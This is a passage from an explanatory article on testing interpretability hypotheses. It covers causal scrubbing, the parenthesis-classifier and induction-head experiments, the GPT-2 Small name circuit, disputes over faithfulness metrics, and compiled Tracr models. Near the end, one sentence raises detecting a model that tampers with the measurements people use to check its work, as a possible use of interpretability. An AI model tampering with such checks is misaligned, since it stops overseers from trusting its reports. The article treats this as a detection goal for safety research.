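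3. A mapping from each step of the simple diagram to one part of the model.

Any part of the model that has no matching step counts as irrelevant.

The mapping implies only that when two inputs share the same value of a part's feature, the part's activation on one can replace its activation on the other, without specifying how the part encodes the feature. Redwood Research acknowledges that this claim is weaker than saying the activation represents the feature.

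### Running the algorithm by hand

In a simple example, a small model receives three numbers and has to output whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Parts A, B and C read the input, and part D combines their outputs into an answer. The hypothesis is that A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D outputs yes if either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number are irrelevant.

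The algorithm starts at the output and works backward. Suppose the input is 5, 6, 7, so the right answer is yes.

1. *Part D.* At least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3. Pick another input at random for which this is also true, say 8, 0, 4. D's output now has to come from this input instead.
2. *Part A.* In 8, 0, 4 the first number is greater than 3. Pick another input at random for which this is true, say 6, 1, 2. Only the first number should matter to A, so keep the 6 and take the other two numbers from a random input. A receives 6, 9, 5.
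3. *Part B.* In 8, 0, 4 the second number is not greater than 3. Pick another such input, say 2, 3, 9, and keep only the 3. B receives 4, 3, 8.
4. *Part C.* Any input will do, say 1, 7, 0.
5. Run A, B and C on these inputs, pass their outputs to D, and compare D's answer with the right answer for 5, 6, 7.

No part of the model has received the original input. If the hypothesis is right, A still outputs yes, B outputs no, and D outputs yes. Both numbers were greater than 3 in the original input but only one is now, so the run also tests whether D gives the same output in both cases. If A were instead comparing the first number with the second, the random 9 could have changed its output.

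Researchers repeat this for many inputs and average the loss. The same rule applies to a model of any size. For each of a part's inputs that the hypothesis treats as important, they draw a new example that matches on the relevant feature and compute the input from it by the same procedure. For all of the part's unimportant inputs together, they draw one random example and use its activations.

The algorithm makes every allowed kind of swap in the same run, so errors in different steps can add up. The swaps are supposed to leave the answer unchanged, whereas in interchange interventions, a related method, a swap may be chosen to change the answer in a predicted way. The algorithm uses a separate example for each path from input to output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

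For the irrelevant parts, the swaps are resampling ablations, which the researchers trust more than zero or mean ablation. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues give the example of a model with a backup part that takes over when another part outputs zero. Zero ablation triggers the backup, so the original part looks useless. A resampled activation doesn't trigger it, so the loss rises as it should.

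### Where the computing happens

A substitution test replaces a component with a surrogate, while causal scrubbing keeps all of the model's own components and uses the hypothesis only to choose which inputs they run on. The tester doesn't need to know what numbers A outputs when the first number is greater than 3, so causal scrubbing can test explanations that are too incomplete to build a surrogate from.

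A pass supports the claim that A's output depends on whether the first number is greater than 3. It does not show how A computes this, because causal scrubbing runs whatever method A uses, however strange, without changing it. To test the method, the researchers would have to divide A into smaller parts and match each one to a step in the simple diagram.

### How the classifier works

Chan and colleagues tried causal scrubbing on a transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each, and the heads can attend to positions both before and after the current one. It outputs its classification at a marker before the first parenthesis. On random strings, about 26% of them balanced, it has an accuracy of 99.99% and a loss of 0.0003.

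From earlier work, they believed that the model applies two tests:

- *Count test:* the string has as many opening parentheses as closing ones.
- *Depth test:* reading from the right, opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones.

A string is balanced if it passes both the count test and the depth test. The model seems to use proportions instead of counts. Let p(i) be the share of opening parentheses from position i to the end of the string. The string passes the count test if p(1) is exactly 0.5, and the depth test if every p(i) is at most 0.5.

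| String | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( ) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | Balanced |
| ) ) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fails the count test |
| ) ( | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 | Fails the depth test |

Head 0.0 appears to compute the proportions. At each position it spreads its attention roughly evenly over that position and all later ones. It writes a vector in one direction for opening parentheses and in nearly the opposite direction for closing ones, so the vectors cancel when there are equal numbers of each. The first two MLP layers convert the proportions into pass-or-fail results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the count test to the marker where the model gives its answer, and head 2.1 does the same for the depth test.

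### From 93% to 72%

The first hypothesis, which covered only the last step, was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the count test, head 2.1 carries the result of the depth test, and no other direct input to the answer matters. For each string, the researchers replaced the output of head 1.0 with its output on a random string that had the same count test result. They did the same for head 2.0, using a separately chosen string. They replaced the output of head 2.1 with its output on a string that had the same depth test result, and took everything else from a random string.

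| Hypothesis | Loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Three heads report the two tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 91% | 93% |
| Adds where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.55 | 87% | 88% |
| Adds a formula for head 0.0 as well | 0.53 | 87% | 88% |
| Adds how head 2.1 checks each position instead | 0.97 | 85% | 77% |
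| The same, with more accurate proportions | 0.68 | 88% | 84% |
| Combines the formula with the more accurate proportions | 1.22 | 82% | 72% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 61% | 0% |

The rise from 88% to 93% came from adding a check of the first parenthesis to the hypothesis. A string such as ") (" passes the count test but begins with a closing parenthesis. Any string with equal counts that begins this way also fails the depth test, so the algorithm doesn't need a separate check, but the model performs one anyway. Under the first hypothesis, a balanced string could receive an activation from ") (", which would make heads 1.0 and 2.0 signal that it was unbalanced. Ruling out these swaps reduced the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. Chan and colleagues point out that they could not have told from the original 88% that a check was missing.

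They next specified how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information, which is partly from head 0.0's output at the first parenthesis. For that output they also wrote a formula:

predicted output = (2p − 1) × (h_open − h_close) / 2

Here h_open and h_close are the vectors the head writes for opening and closing parentheses. The researchers split the head's real output into the formula's prediction and a remaining error, then replaced the error with the one from a random string. This is close to a substitution test, because the formula has to supply all the useful information. The score stayed at 88%, which is good evidence for the formula but not for the rest of the hypothesis.

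The loss rose more when the researchers tested the account of head 2.1. To test whether this head checks every position separately, they took its input at each position from a different string, and the loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61. One false sign of failure is enough for the head to mark a string as unbalanced. If each of 40 positions had only a 3% chance of giving such a sign, about 70% of balanced strings would contain at least one.

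Some of these false signs arose because head 0.0 also attends slightly to earlier parentheses. Allowing for this raised the score from 77% to 84%. The final hypothesis combines the two detailed accounts and draws on up to 51 strings to produce one answer. Its loss is roughly the sum of the losses from the two accounts.

### A constant guess would score 87%

The percentages in the table are the usual fraction of loss recovered, except that the zero point is the loss with shuffled labels instead of the loss after an ablation. Because the original loss is almost zero, each percentage is about 1 − scrubbed loss / shuffled loss.

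The shuffled loss, 4.30, comes from comparing the model's answer for each string with the label of another string chosen at random. Chan and colleagues chose this zero point because they wanted to explain why the model makes its guesses, and shuffling corresponds to having no explanation.

The loss after shuffling is a very lenient zero point. The model assigns nearly all the probability to one answer every time, and after shuffling that answer is wrong 39% of the time. Each of these mistakes adds about 11 to the loss on average, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of less than 1 in 50,000.

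Now consider a guesser that never looks at the string and always gives it a 26% chance of being balanced. The guesser gets:

loss = −(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.57

The constant guess, with a loss of 0.57, scores 1 − 0.57 / 4.30, or about 87%, on the researchers' scale. The first hypothesis scored 88%, but its loss of 0.52 has a standard error of 0.04, so it can't be clearly distinguished from the constant guess. The most detailed hypothesis does much worse than the guess, with a loss of 1.22. With the constant guess as the zero point, the first hypothesis would recover 9%, the version with the opening parenthesis 48%, and the most detailed version −113%.

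The scale also makes important omissions look small. In one control, the researchers gave heads 1.0 and 2.0 the output of head 0.0 on a random string, which removed the information these heads need for the count test. The hypothesis still scored 84%, four points below the version that kept this information.

After publication, one of the researchers pointed out the comparison with a constant guess in a comment, apologized for leaving it out, and defended the result. Swapping in real activations leaves the model as confident as before, so the loss is high when the swaps make it wrong. A constant guess avoids these large losses. The researcher expected the scrubbed model to beat the constant guess easily if the model's confidence were adjusted first.

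The accuracy figures support this. The most detailed version gets 82% of strings right, while always answering "unbalanced" gets 74%. If it gave the same answers, each with 82% confidence, its loss would be −(0.82 × ln 0.82 + 0.18 × ln 0.18), or 0.47, which is lower than the constant guess's 0.57. The scrubbed model has therefore kept some information about the strings. But measured from the constant guess, the adjusted version recovers only about 18% of the loss, far below 72%.

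Chan and colleagues describe the score as "not very meaningful as a fraction", and some of the team later doubted whether they knew how to interpret it at all. The score is safer for comparing two hypotheses about the same model, as with the opening parenthesis, than for judging how much of the model anyone understands.

### Features that go together

A hypothesis can name the wrong feature and still score well if that feature nearly always has the same value as the right one. If the two features agree on every input in the dataset, they lead to the same swaps and the same score. Chan and colleagues expect all their claims about the parenthesis model to be slightly wrong in this way, since many features of a random string are related to whether it is balanced.

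Some claims can't be tested because the dataset has no suitable inputs to swap. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at three specific positions, each followed by a particular surname. There is probably only one such text on the web. Continuous quantities cause a similar problem, because the algorithm swaps activations only between inputs with exactly equal values. Inputs with values of 0.500 and 0.501 count as different, even if the model treats them almost identically.

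### Errors that cancel

Wrong hypotheses can also pass when a swap helps on some inputs and hurts on others. Imagine a program that should add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1. The program adds them all correctly but then adds an extra 2, so its error is always 2. Someone proposes, wrongly, that it ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing then replaces the last number at random:

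| Change to the last number | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 |
| −1 becomes +1 | 25% | 4 |
| +1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%. This kind of cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes, because a swap can't improve on a perfect answer.

Comparing the program's output on each list before and after the swap would reveal the problem, since half of the outputs change. A reader of the appendix, also titled *Causal scrubbing*, suggested this comparison. The researchers prefer average loss because it doesn't require them to explain the model's noise.

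Comparing outputs would also miss errors that cancel within a single input. Chan and colleagues describe a model in which one head adds 10 to the logit of the right token, another subtracts 3, and the remaining components add 3. A hypothesis that mentions only the first head predicts the correct total of 10, even though it omits the rest. Some real heads do lower the right token's logit, such as head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small. Chan and colleagues don't expect exact cancellation to be common, but it could happen if someone kept adding helpful components to a hypothesis until the total came out right.

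Splitting up a model's errors can also improve the score. Suppose an error is either +2 or −2, and a hypothesis treats it as the sum of two errors, each +1 or −1, that may come from different inputs. Half the time the two cancel, so the average squared error falls from 4 to 2. Something similar happened with the parenthesis model. When the researchers divided head 2.1's input at each position into several terms and took these from different strings, the score rose from 77% to as high as 84%, although making a hypothesis more detailed normally lowers the score. They concluded that the swaps had diluted the false signs of failure, and they didn't count the improvement as genuine.

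### Knowledge that the model doesn't have

Their most extreme example is a guessing game. The model receives a number and is asked for the last binary digit of the number's hash, a scrambled version that the model can't compute. In easy rounds, a right answer scores 2 and a wrong one −1. In hard rounds, a right answer scores 10 and a wrong one −20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0. The model does best by guessing in easy rounds and saying "I don't know" in hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points.

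A false hypothesis could be that the model guesses in easy rounds and answers correctly in hard ones. Under this hypothesis, a hard round whose right answer is 1 is equivalent to an easy round in which the model guesses 1, so the algorithm may swap them. About half the time, the output for a hard round now comes from an easy round whose guess matches the right answer, and it scores 10. This raises the overall average to about 2.6 points.

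The extra points arise because the researchers used the right answers to choose the swaps. A result so far above the original would look suspicious. In a larger model, however, a similar gain could offset the damage from a mistake elsewhere in the hypothesis, and the total would look normal.

### Different computations inside one step

Causal scrubbing doesn't test whether a hypothesis correctly describes how a step is computed. Suppose a program takes two positive numbers, x and y, and checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y. A hypothesis with the single step "x is greater than y" gets a perfect score because the two checks always agree on positive numbers. They disagree when x is −1 and y is 1, so someone who took the hypothesis literally would make wrong predictions about negative numbers.

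A more detailed hypothesis can catch such differences. If a hypothesis described a mergesort program as quicksort, with a separate step for every stage, the swaps would disrupt the sorting. The method distinguishes algorithms only as finely as the hypothesis does. A vague hypothesis passes more easily than a detailed one, and the method has no built-in reward for detail. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix notes that researchers could redraw the whole model as a lookup table, which would satisfy the formal rules without explaining anything.

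### Adding an adversary

Chan and colleagues propose catching incomplete hypotheses by letting an adversary, either a person or a program, add claims to them. The combined hypothesis allows a swap only if both the original hypothesis and the adversary's additions allow it. If the score then changes considerably, the original hypothesis omitted something important.

In the example with the three contributions, the adversary would add the head that subtracts 3. The predicted total would drop from 10 to 7 and no longer match the model, so the researchers would have to look for the missing 3. For the parenthesis model, the adversary would require all the terms at each position to come from the same string, which would bring the score back down from 84% to 77%.

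Chan and colleagues write that this procedure solves all of their own counterexamples, but it wouldn't catch the false claim about the adding program. Whatever restrictions the adversary adds, the last number is still +1 as often as −1 after the swaps, so the average error remains 2. A stricter adversary could choose the most harmful swap for each input instead of a random one. Every list ending in −1 would then receive a +1, and the average error would rise to 3. The proofs by Gross and colleagues similarly assume the worst case wherever an explanation leaves something unspecified.

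The adversary may also want to redraw the model's computation in a way that doesn't fit the original diagram. The team didn't know how to combine two hypotheses that draw the computation differently. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had worked on much the same problem, hadn't solved it either. Chan and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because redrawing the computation was important in practice. The head 0.0 formula, for example, depended on splitting the head's output into a prediction and an error.

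Even if the adversary works, its objections might not lead to explanations that people can use. Each objection adds detail to the hypothesis, and the researchers expect that, by default, humans will be unable to understand the explanations that survive.

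## Causal scrubbing of two language-model circuits

Besides the parenthesis classifier, which did one artificial task, Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to two models of ordinary English. Researchers already had well-known explanations of how the first, a small model, continues repeated phrases and how the second, GPT-2 Small, finishes a sentence with the right name.

### The textbook account of induction heads

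Induction heads continue a phrase that has appeared before. Say a story mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The model splits the surname into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so the next token should be "ley". In the textbook account, two heads in successive layers produce this prediction:

1. At the first "ley", a *previous-token head* in layer 0 records that the token before it was "urs".
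2. At the second "urs", an induction head in layer 1 looks for a position that follows an earlier "urs". It finds the first "ley" and attends to it.
3. The induction head copies "ley" to the output, which raises its probability.

Under this hypothesis, the induction head's query comes from the current token, its keys come from the previous-token head, and its values come directly from the tokens it attends to.

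The researchers tested these claims in a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP layers. Two heads in layer 1 looked like induction heads. The test positions came from web text and were limited to tokens after which repeating an earlier continuation is often a good guess. The researchers didn't check whether repetition was correct at each position, so predicting well still required copying selectively.

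Replacing the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Every score is a share of this 0.053 gap, so 0% is the loss of an otherwise intact model whose induction heads have no information about the text. This scale is much stricter than the one for the parenthesis classifier, where 0% was the loss with shuffled labels.

The researchers tested each claim by replacing everything it implied was irrelevant with its counterpart from the other text. Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90% of the gap, the claim about keys 79%, and the claim about queries 51%. When all three were tested together, they recovered only 35%. Each separate test had left the head's other two inputs intact, which made the full account look better than it was.

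### From 35% to 86%

The researchers then changed the account step by step and tested each version in the same way.

| Account | Values | Keys | Queries | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 90% | 79% | 51% | 35% |
| Adds the other layer 0 heads, with attention patterns from another text | 97% | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Lets keys and queries depend on the last three tokens | 97% | 91% | 87% | 76% |
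| Leaves four layer 0 heads unrestricted | 97% | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| Describes three of those heads with a simple rule | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first change accounted for the other heads in layer 0. Many of them attend partly to the current token, which alters its vector in a predictable way, and the induction heads have presumably learned to use the altered vector. The researchers kept this effect but took the attention patterns from the other text, so the layer 0 heads couldn't respond to the context.

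The second change covered longer matches. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier text, and an induction head might respond more strongly to two matching tokens than to one. Letting the keys and queries use the current token and the two before it raised the combined score to 76%.

Much of the remaining loss came from three heads in layer 0 that attend to every copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, they also attend to every earlier "Democratic". This has almost the same effect as attending only to the current token, because all the copies carry the same information at that stage. But an attention pattern taken from another text points to the positions of the copies in *that* text, so the heads pick up unrelated words. When these three heads and the previous-token head were run normally, the score rose to 91%.

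The version that scored 91%, however, specifies only that these four heads matter, not what they do. The researchers preferred the last version in the table. For the queries, they replaced the three heads' outputs with what the heads would output if they attended only to the current token, plus the error in that approximation, taken from the other text. For the keys, they returned to the earlier restrictions. The score fell to 86%, but this version included a testable rule for what the three heads do.

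The introduction to their detailed write-up gives 89% instead. That figure comes from a further refinement in an appendix, which allows for some cases where the previous-token head behaves unusually. In "I've", for example, the head skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". The researchers acknowledge that their rule for these exceptions is somewhat wrong, because it groups together several kinds of unusual behavior.

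The textbook mechanism seems to exist in this model, but it leaves out much of what makes the heads useful. Specialists were not very surprised, and some of the researchers who proposed the original account guessed roughly the right scores when the team described the experiment to them. All these scores are for the selected tokens only, and scores were lower when the team measured the loss on every token.

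### Completing a sentence with the right name

The explanation of GPT-2 Small is more ambitious because it covers a whole task from input to output. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied the familiar task of completing "John and Mary went out, and Mary gave a drink to", which they call *indirect object identification*. Their circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes, and it works roughly like this:

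1. At the second "Mary", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has appeared before. Induction heads detect the same thing with help from previous-token heads.
2. At the end of the sentence, a fourth class of heads picks up this information and steers later heads away from "Mary".
3. The name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "John", and copy it to the output.

The other two classes are the backup heads, which take over if the name movers fail, and suppression heads such as 10.7.

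To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside it, taking the averages from sentences with the same wording but three different names, so that no name was repeated. They left the MLP layers running as usual because the explanation doesn't cover them. They then measured how much higher the right name's logit was than the wrong name's, on average. After the ablation, this difference was 87% of the intact model's.

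Variengien later tested the same explanation with causal scrubbing, taking activations from sentences with the same wording but different names wherever the explanation allowed it. The circuit kept only 50% of the lead. It kept 22% in a stricter version, where the heads inside the circuit could influence one another directly but not through the MLP layers between them.

The results also varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first test and 64 in the second, compared with about 30 in the intact model. If the scores followed a bell curve, the altered model would have scored the wrong name higher than the right one in about a fifth of the sentences in the first test and over a third in the second. Variengien couldn't explain the variation but suspected that different names trigger different mechanisms in the model.

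### Why 87% became 50%

One of the two reasons Variengien suggests for the lower score is that resampling did more damage than mean ablation, probably because resampling can supply a false signal about the name instead of no signal.

The other reason is that causal scrubbing restricts the connections between heads as well as the heads themselves. In the explanation, the induction heads influence the name movers only through the heads that steer the name movers. But in the original test, the name movers and every other later component could also read the induction heads' correct output directly from the residual stream. Causal scrubbing replaced that output with the output from another sentence on every route outside the explanation. The results therefore show that these heads are nearly enough for the task on average (87%), but that the connections drawn between them are not (50%).

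Nobody appears to have measured how much of the drop comes from each cause. The result lowered Variengien's opinion of the explanation, but Variengien still concluded that the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the task, although many other paths also matter and are hard to describe briefly.

### Scores that depend on the method

Seemingly minor choices can change the score a great deal even without causal scrubbing. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reviewed seven studies for *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then retested the name circuit with several methods:

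- Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, raised the score substantially.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, as Variengien had suspected, though the difference was clear only when they ablated whole heads.
- Ablating at every position in the sentence, without regard to the positions the circuit specifies, lowered the score.
- Using more sentences to calculate the averages for mean ablation raised it.

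The combination that best matches the original explanation specifies both connections and positions, and its median score was well above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it doesn't reproduce the model's behavior accurately. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang's team would have been much less confident in the circuit if their own method had produced such scores.

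Even the order of the arithmetic affects the circuit's score. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 logits on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's leads are 2 and 1.5. Adding up the leads first gives 3.5 / 5, or 70%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 150%, which average to 100%. Wang and colleagues had used the first method, which gave their circuit lower scores.

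The errors in this example cancel, and Miller and colleagues found much of the same cancellation in the real circuit. Results for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

Some of these disagreements have no correct answer, because the ablation partly defines the task. The averages in the original test come from sentences that also end where a name belongs, so they preserve the information that the next word should be a name. A circuit tested this way only has to determine which name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit must also determine that a name is needed. Both tasks are reasonable, but they need different circuits.

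### Comparing circuits with random ones

A score of 50% or 87% would be easier to judge beside the scores of other circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made such comparisons for six circuits. Two came from models compiled from known programs and four from trained transformers. They first applied three strict tests:

- *Equivalence:* the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better on a random input.
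- *Independence:* with the circuit removed, the rest of the model's performance has no statistical relation to the full model's.
- *Minimality:* every connection in the circuit matters more than one added at random.

The compiled circuits behaved as expected. A circuit for induction in a small model passed the tests of independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The name circuit failed all three, as did another GPT-2 Small circuit, which picks a year later than a given one. (A pass on equivalence or independence means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss one.)

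The name circuit did much better against random circuits and was significantly more faithful than ones containing 90% of the model's connections. But it also contained unnecessary parts, since removing about 20% of its connections made little difference to its faithfulness. The same was true of removing about 50% of the connections in the circuit that compares years.

Removing a circuit to see how much damage it does was an unreliable check. For both GPT-2 Small circuits, replacing activations throughout the whole model with those from an altered input did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. This didn't happen with zero ablation, so Shi and colleagues attribute it to how the altered inputs were built. They conclude that the circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random pieces of the model.

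### A common benchmark

Researchers have since tried to agree on a method. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced *MIB*, a benchmark that fixes the tasks, the models and the altered input paired with each prompt. They also point out that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the parts that help a model do a task, and finding all the parts that affect it, including those that hurt performance. Omitting a suppression head such as 10.7 might improve the first kind of score and worsen the second.

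MIB therefore has a separate measure for each goal. The one for matching the model's behavior is:

distance = average over circuit sizes of |1 − fraction recovered|

The sizes range from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and a perfect result is 0. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so a circuit that reaches 120% gets the same penalty as one that reaches 80%.

On the name task in GPT-2 Small, random circuits scored 0.75, and the best search method scored 0.02. A method that needs less compute scored 0.03 when it found circuits using the benchmark's altered inputs, but 0.29 when it used mean ablation. So circuits chosen with one kind of ablation may do much worse when tested with another. Scores were also worse on harder tasks. On difficult science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the best score was 0.18, against 0.74 for random circuits.

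A distance of 0.02 or 0.03 looks far better than Variengien's 50%, but it reflects little about small circuits, because circuits with more than 10% of the connections make up 90% of the average. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the connections, and everything from 5% upward, would still score about 0.035. The scores also cover only where the computation happens. The circuits are lists of connections and don't describe what any head does, so even a perfect score would leave most of the explanation missing. A separate part of MIB tests whether chosen features inside a model play the role of a particular variable, such as the carry in addition.

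A shared standard is still an improvement for comparing search methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a later competition, uses the same two measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a new search method on Llama 3.1 and takes the older methods' scores from the MIB paper. Such a comparison would not have been possible with seven studies using seven different methods.

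### Two readings of a low score

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, was at first unsure what to make of the low scores. In a comment a few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote that the biggest regret of the project was thinking they knew how to interpret the numbers. Scores around 95% would have suggested that the explanations were basically correct. Scores of 20% or 50% meant only that they were partly correct, and Shlegeris couldn't say whether that made them good enough or basically useless.

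In a later review, Shlegeris said more definitely that the work's main contribution had been negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research a few months later. Shlegeris was glad they did, and thought that others had avoided causal scrubbing partly because it shows that their explanations are bad.

Neel Nanda welcomed the method when it came out but worried that its standard for what counts as a circuit was too strict. A year later, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated the question in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue that included Shlegeris. One participant argued that any ablation puts the model in a somewhat unnatural state. For instance, resampling can introduce strange information, and removing one head can disrupt another that normally cancels part of its effect. Some of the lost performance might then be caused by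 the test rather than by flaws in the explanation.

Others have used causal scrubbing with more success on very small models. One commenter reported that the account of modular addition held up quite well, and two other researchers used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. Some explanations can therefore pass such tests, but the standard may still be too strict for explanations of language models, which may rely on many small effects that no short explanation could include.

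The induction results are probably the best evidence on this point. The score rose from 35% to 86% after the researchers found specific things that the textbook account left out, such as the heads that attend to repeated words. The model, the loss gap and the kind of swap were the same, so the test hadn't become easier in general. At least in that model, most of the missing performance came from an incomplete explanation. The evidence from the name circuit is weaker because resampling itself may account for part of the drop from 87%.

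A high score wouldn't prove an explanation right either, because errors can cancel, as the examples in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also show.

### How high a score is enough

The participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* also disagreed about what score an explanation needs. One argued for about 99% in large models, because GPT-2 Small is most of the way to GPT-4's performance when measured from mean ablation. An explanation that recovered 90% of GPT-4's performance could cover only abilities that much weaker models share and miss everything that makes GPT-4 potentially dangerous. By the participant's rough estimate, anything below 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

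Another participant found this compelling but replied that the gap between two such models may come from a few crucial places where the better one is right, rather than from a slight advantage everywhere. Explaining those places could be valuable even if the overall score stayed low. The participant also admitted they would be notably less optimistic about the field if it needed 99%. Rohin Shah commented that researchers don't reach 99% with a reasonably small explanation, even for a single piece of a model's behavior.

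Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has also become less ambitious. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he said he had once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully but now regards interpretability as one useful tool among many.

### Judging an explanation by what people can do with it

Shlegeris proposed avoiding the dispute by judging explanations on whether they help with some other task, such as constructing inputs on which the model fails or telling which of two mechanisms the model is using. Researchers could still use the causal scrubbing score to search for explanations, just as developers train language models to reduce perplexity but judge them largely by the quality of their writing. Shlegeris later suggested more practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements that people use to check its work.

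Under this standard, no fixed percentage separates a good explanation from a bad one. An explanation that recovers 50% of the loss might be enough to predict a particular failure, just as the description of the bracket-counting circuit in Gao and colleagues' sparse model predicted the model's mistakes on long lists. One that recovers 99% could be useless if the failure lies in the missing 1%. A similar test of the name circuit would be to have someone who had studied it predict which sentences GPT-2 Small gets wrong. The wide variation between sentences suggests that the current explanation would do poorly.

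Success on a downstream task is weak evidence for an explanation if the task is easy to do without it. For example, someone might use trial and error to find inputs that break a model, without using the circuit. Shlegeris's collaborators therefore wanted comparisons with other methods, including ones that use a model's internal activations without interpreting them. If such a method detects tampering just as well, the explanation may still be correct, but it hasn't helped with the task.

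## Models compiled from known programs

When an explanation of a trained network scores 50%, it is hard to tell whether the explanation or the test is at fault, because nobody knows the correct explanation. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a program, turning it into a network, and checking whether their methods recover the program. A network whose weights come from a program is called a *compiled model*.

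### From three lines of code to a transformer

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer's components can do. Operations that act on each position separately, such as tripling every number in a list, correspond to MLP layers. Moving information between positions takes two operations. *Select* builds a table of ones and zeros marking which positions each position draws on, much like an attention pattern. *Aggregate* then averages the values at the selected positions.

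Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

is_x = (tokens == "x")

prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)

frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)

The first line marks every "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the text "xacx", the program gives:

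| Letter | is_x | Marks averaged | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

Tracr first works out which values each variable can take. It then converts each operation into an MLP layer or an attention head and arranges these so that each component's inputs are computed before it runs. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. The model for this program has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the letters, the positions and a constant. An MLP layer writes is_x into one of the remaining two, and an attention head in the next layer averages is_x and writes the fraction into the other. The model also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP layer at the end that do nothing, because the design always alternates attention and MLP layers.

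Tracr makes an attention head follow a table of ones and zeros by multiplying the attention scores by 100 before the softmax. The selected positions then share the attention almost equally, and the others get almost none. If the program selects nothing, the head attends to a marker at the start of the text, which acts much like the attention sinks in trained models.

The marker also allows an attention head to count, although attention can only average. The head spreads its attention equally over the marker and the *w* selected positions, so the marker gets a share of 1/(1 + *w*), which an MLP layer converts into *w*. With three selected positions, the share is 1/4 and the result is 3. For each number in a list, a sorting program uses this method to count how many numbers in the list are no larger than it. That count is the number's place in the sorted list, and a second attention layer moves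 the number there.

### Squeezing a compiled model

Compiled models are far tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a dimension. An interpretability method could exploit this tidiness to do well on compiled models and then fail on a trained network. RASP also can't describe a component that makes a word slightly more or less likely, as many heads in language models do.

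To make the models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions and kept the other weights frozen. The training penalized wrong answers and any difference from the original model's output at each layer. The fraction program worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8 dimensions, the matrix discarded the dimensions for the letters "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need, and the dimensions for the positions overlapped.

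The sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. The compiled version has a separate dimension for each position in the sorted list, while the compressed version seems to store the position as a single number. The compressed model had therefore departed from the original program despite a penalty for doing so, and measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

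Lindner and colleagues also suggest compiling only part of a model and using it as a stand-in inside a trained network. Over time, researchers could build a library of programs that represent what they think networks learn.

### Swapping one step of a computation

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained new networks to follow known programs. Their training uses *interchange interventions*, which come from causal abstraction, the theory of when a program correctly describes a network's internal steps. Geiger and colleagues developed much of this theory for neural networks.

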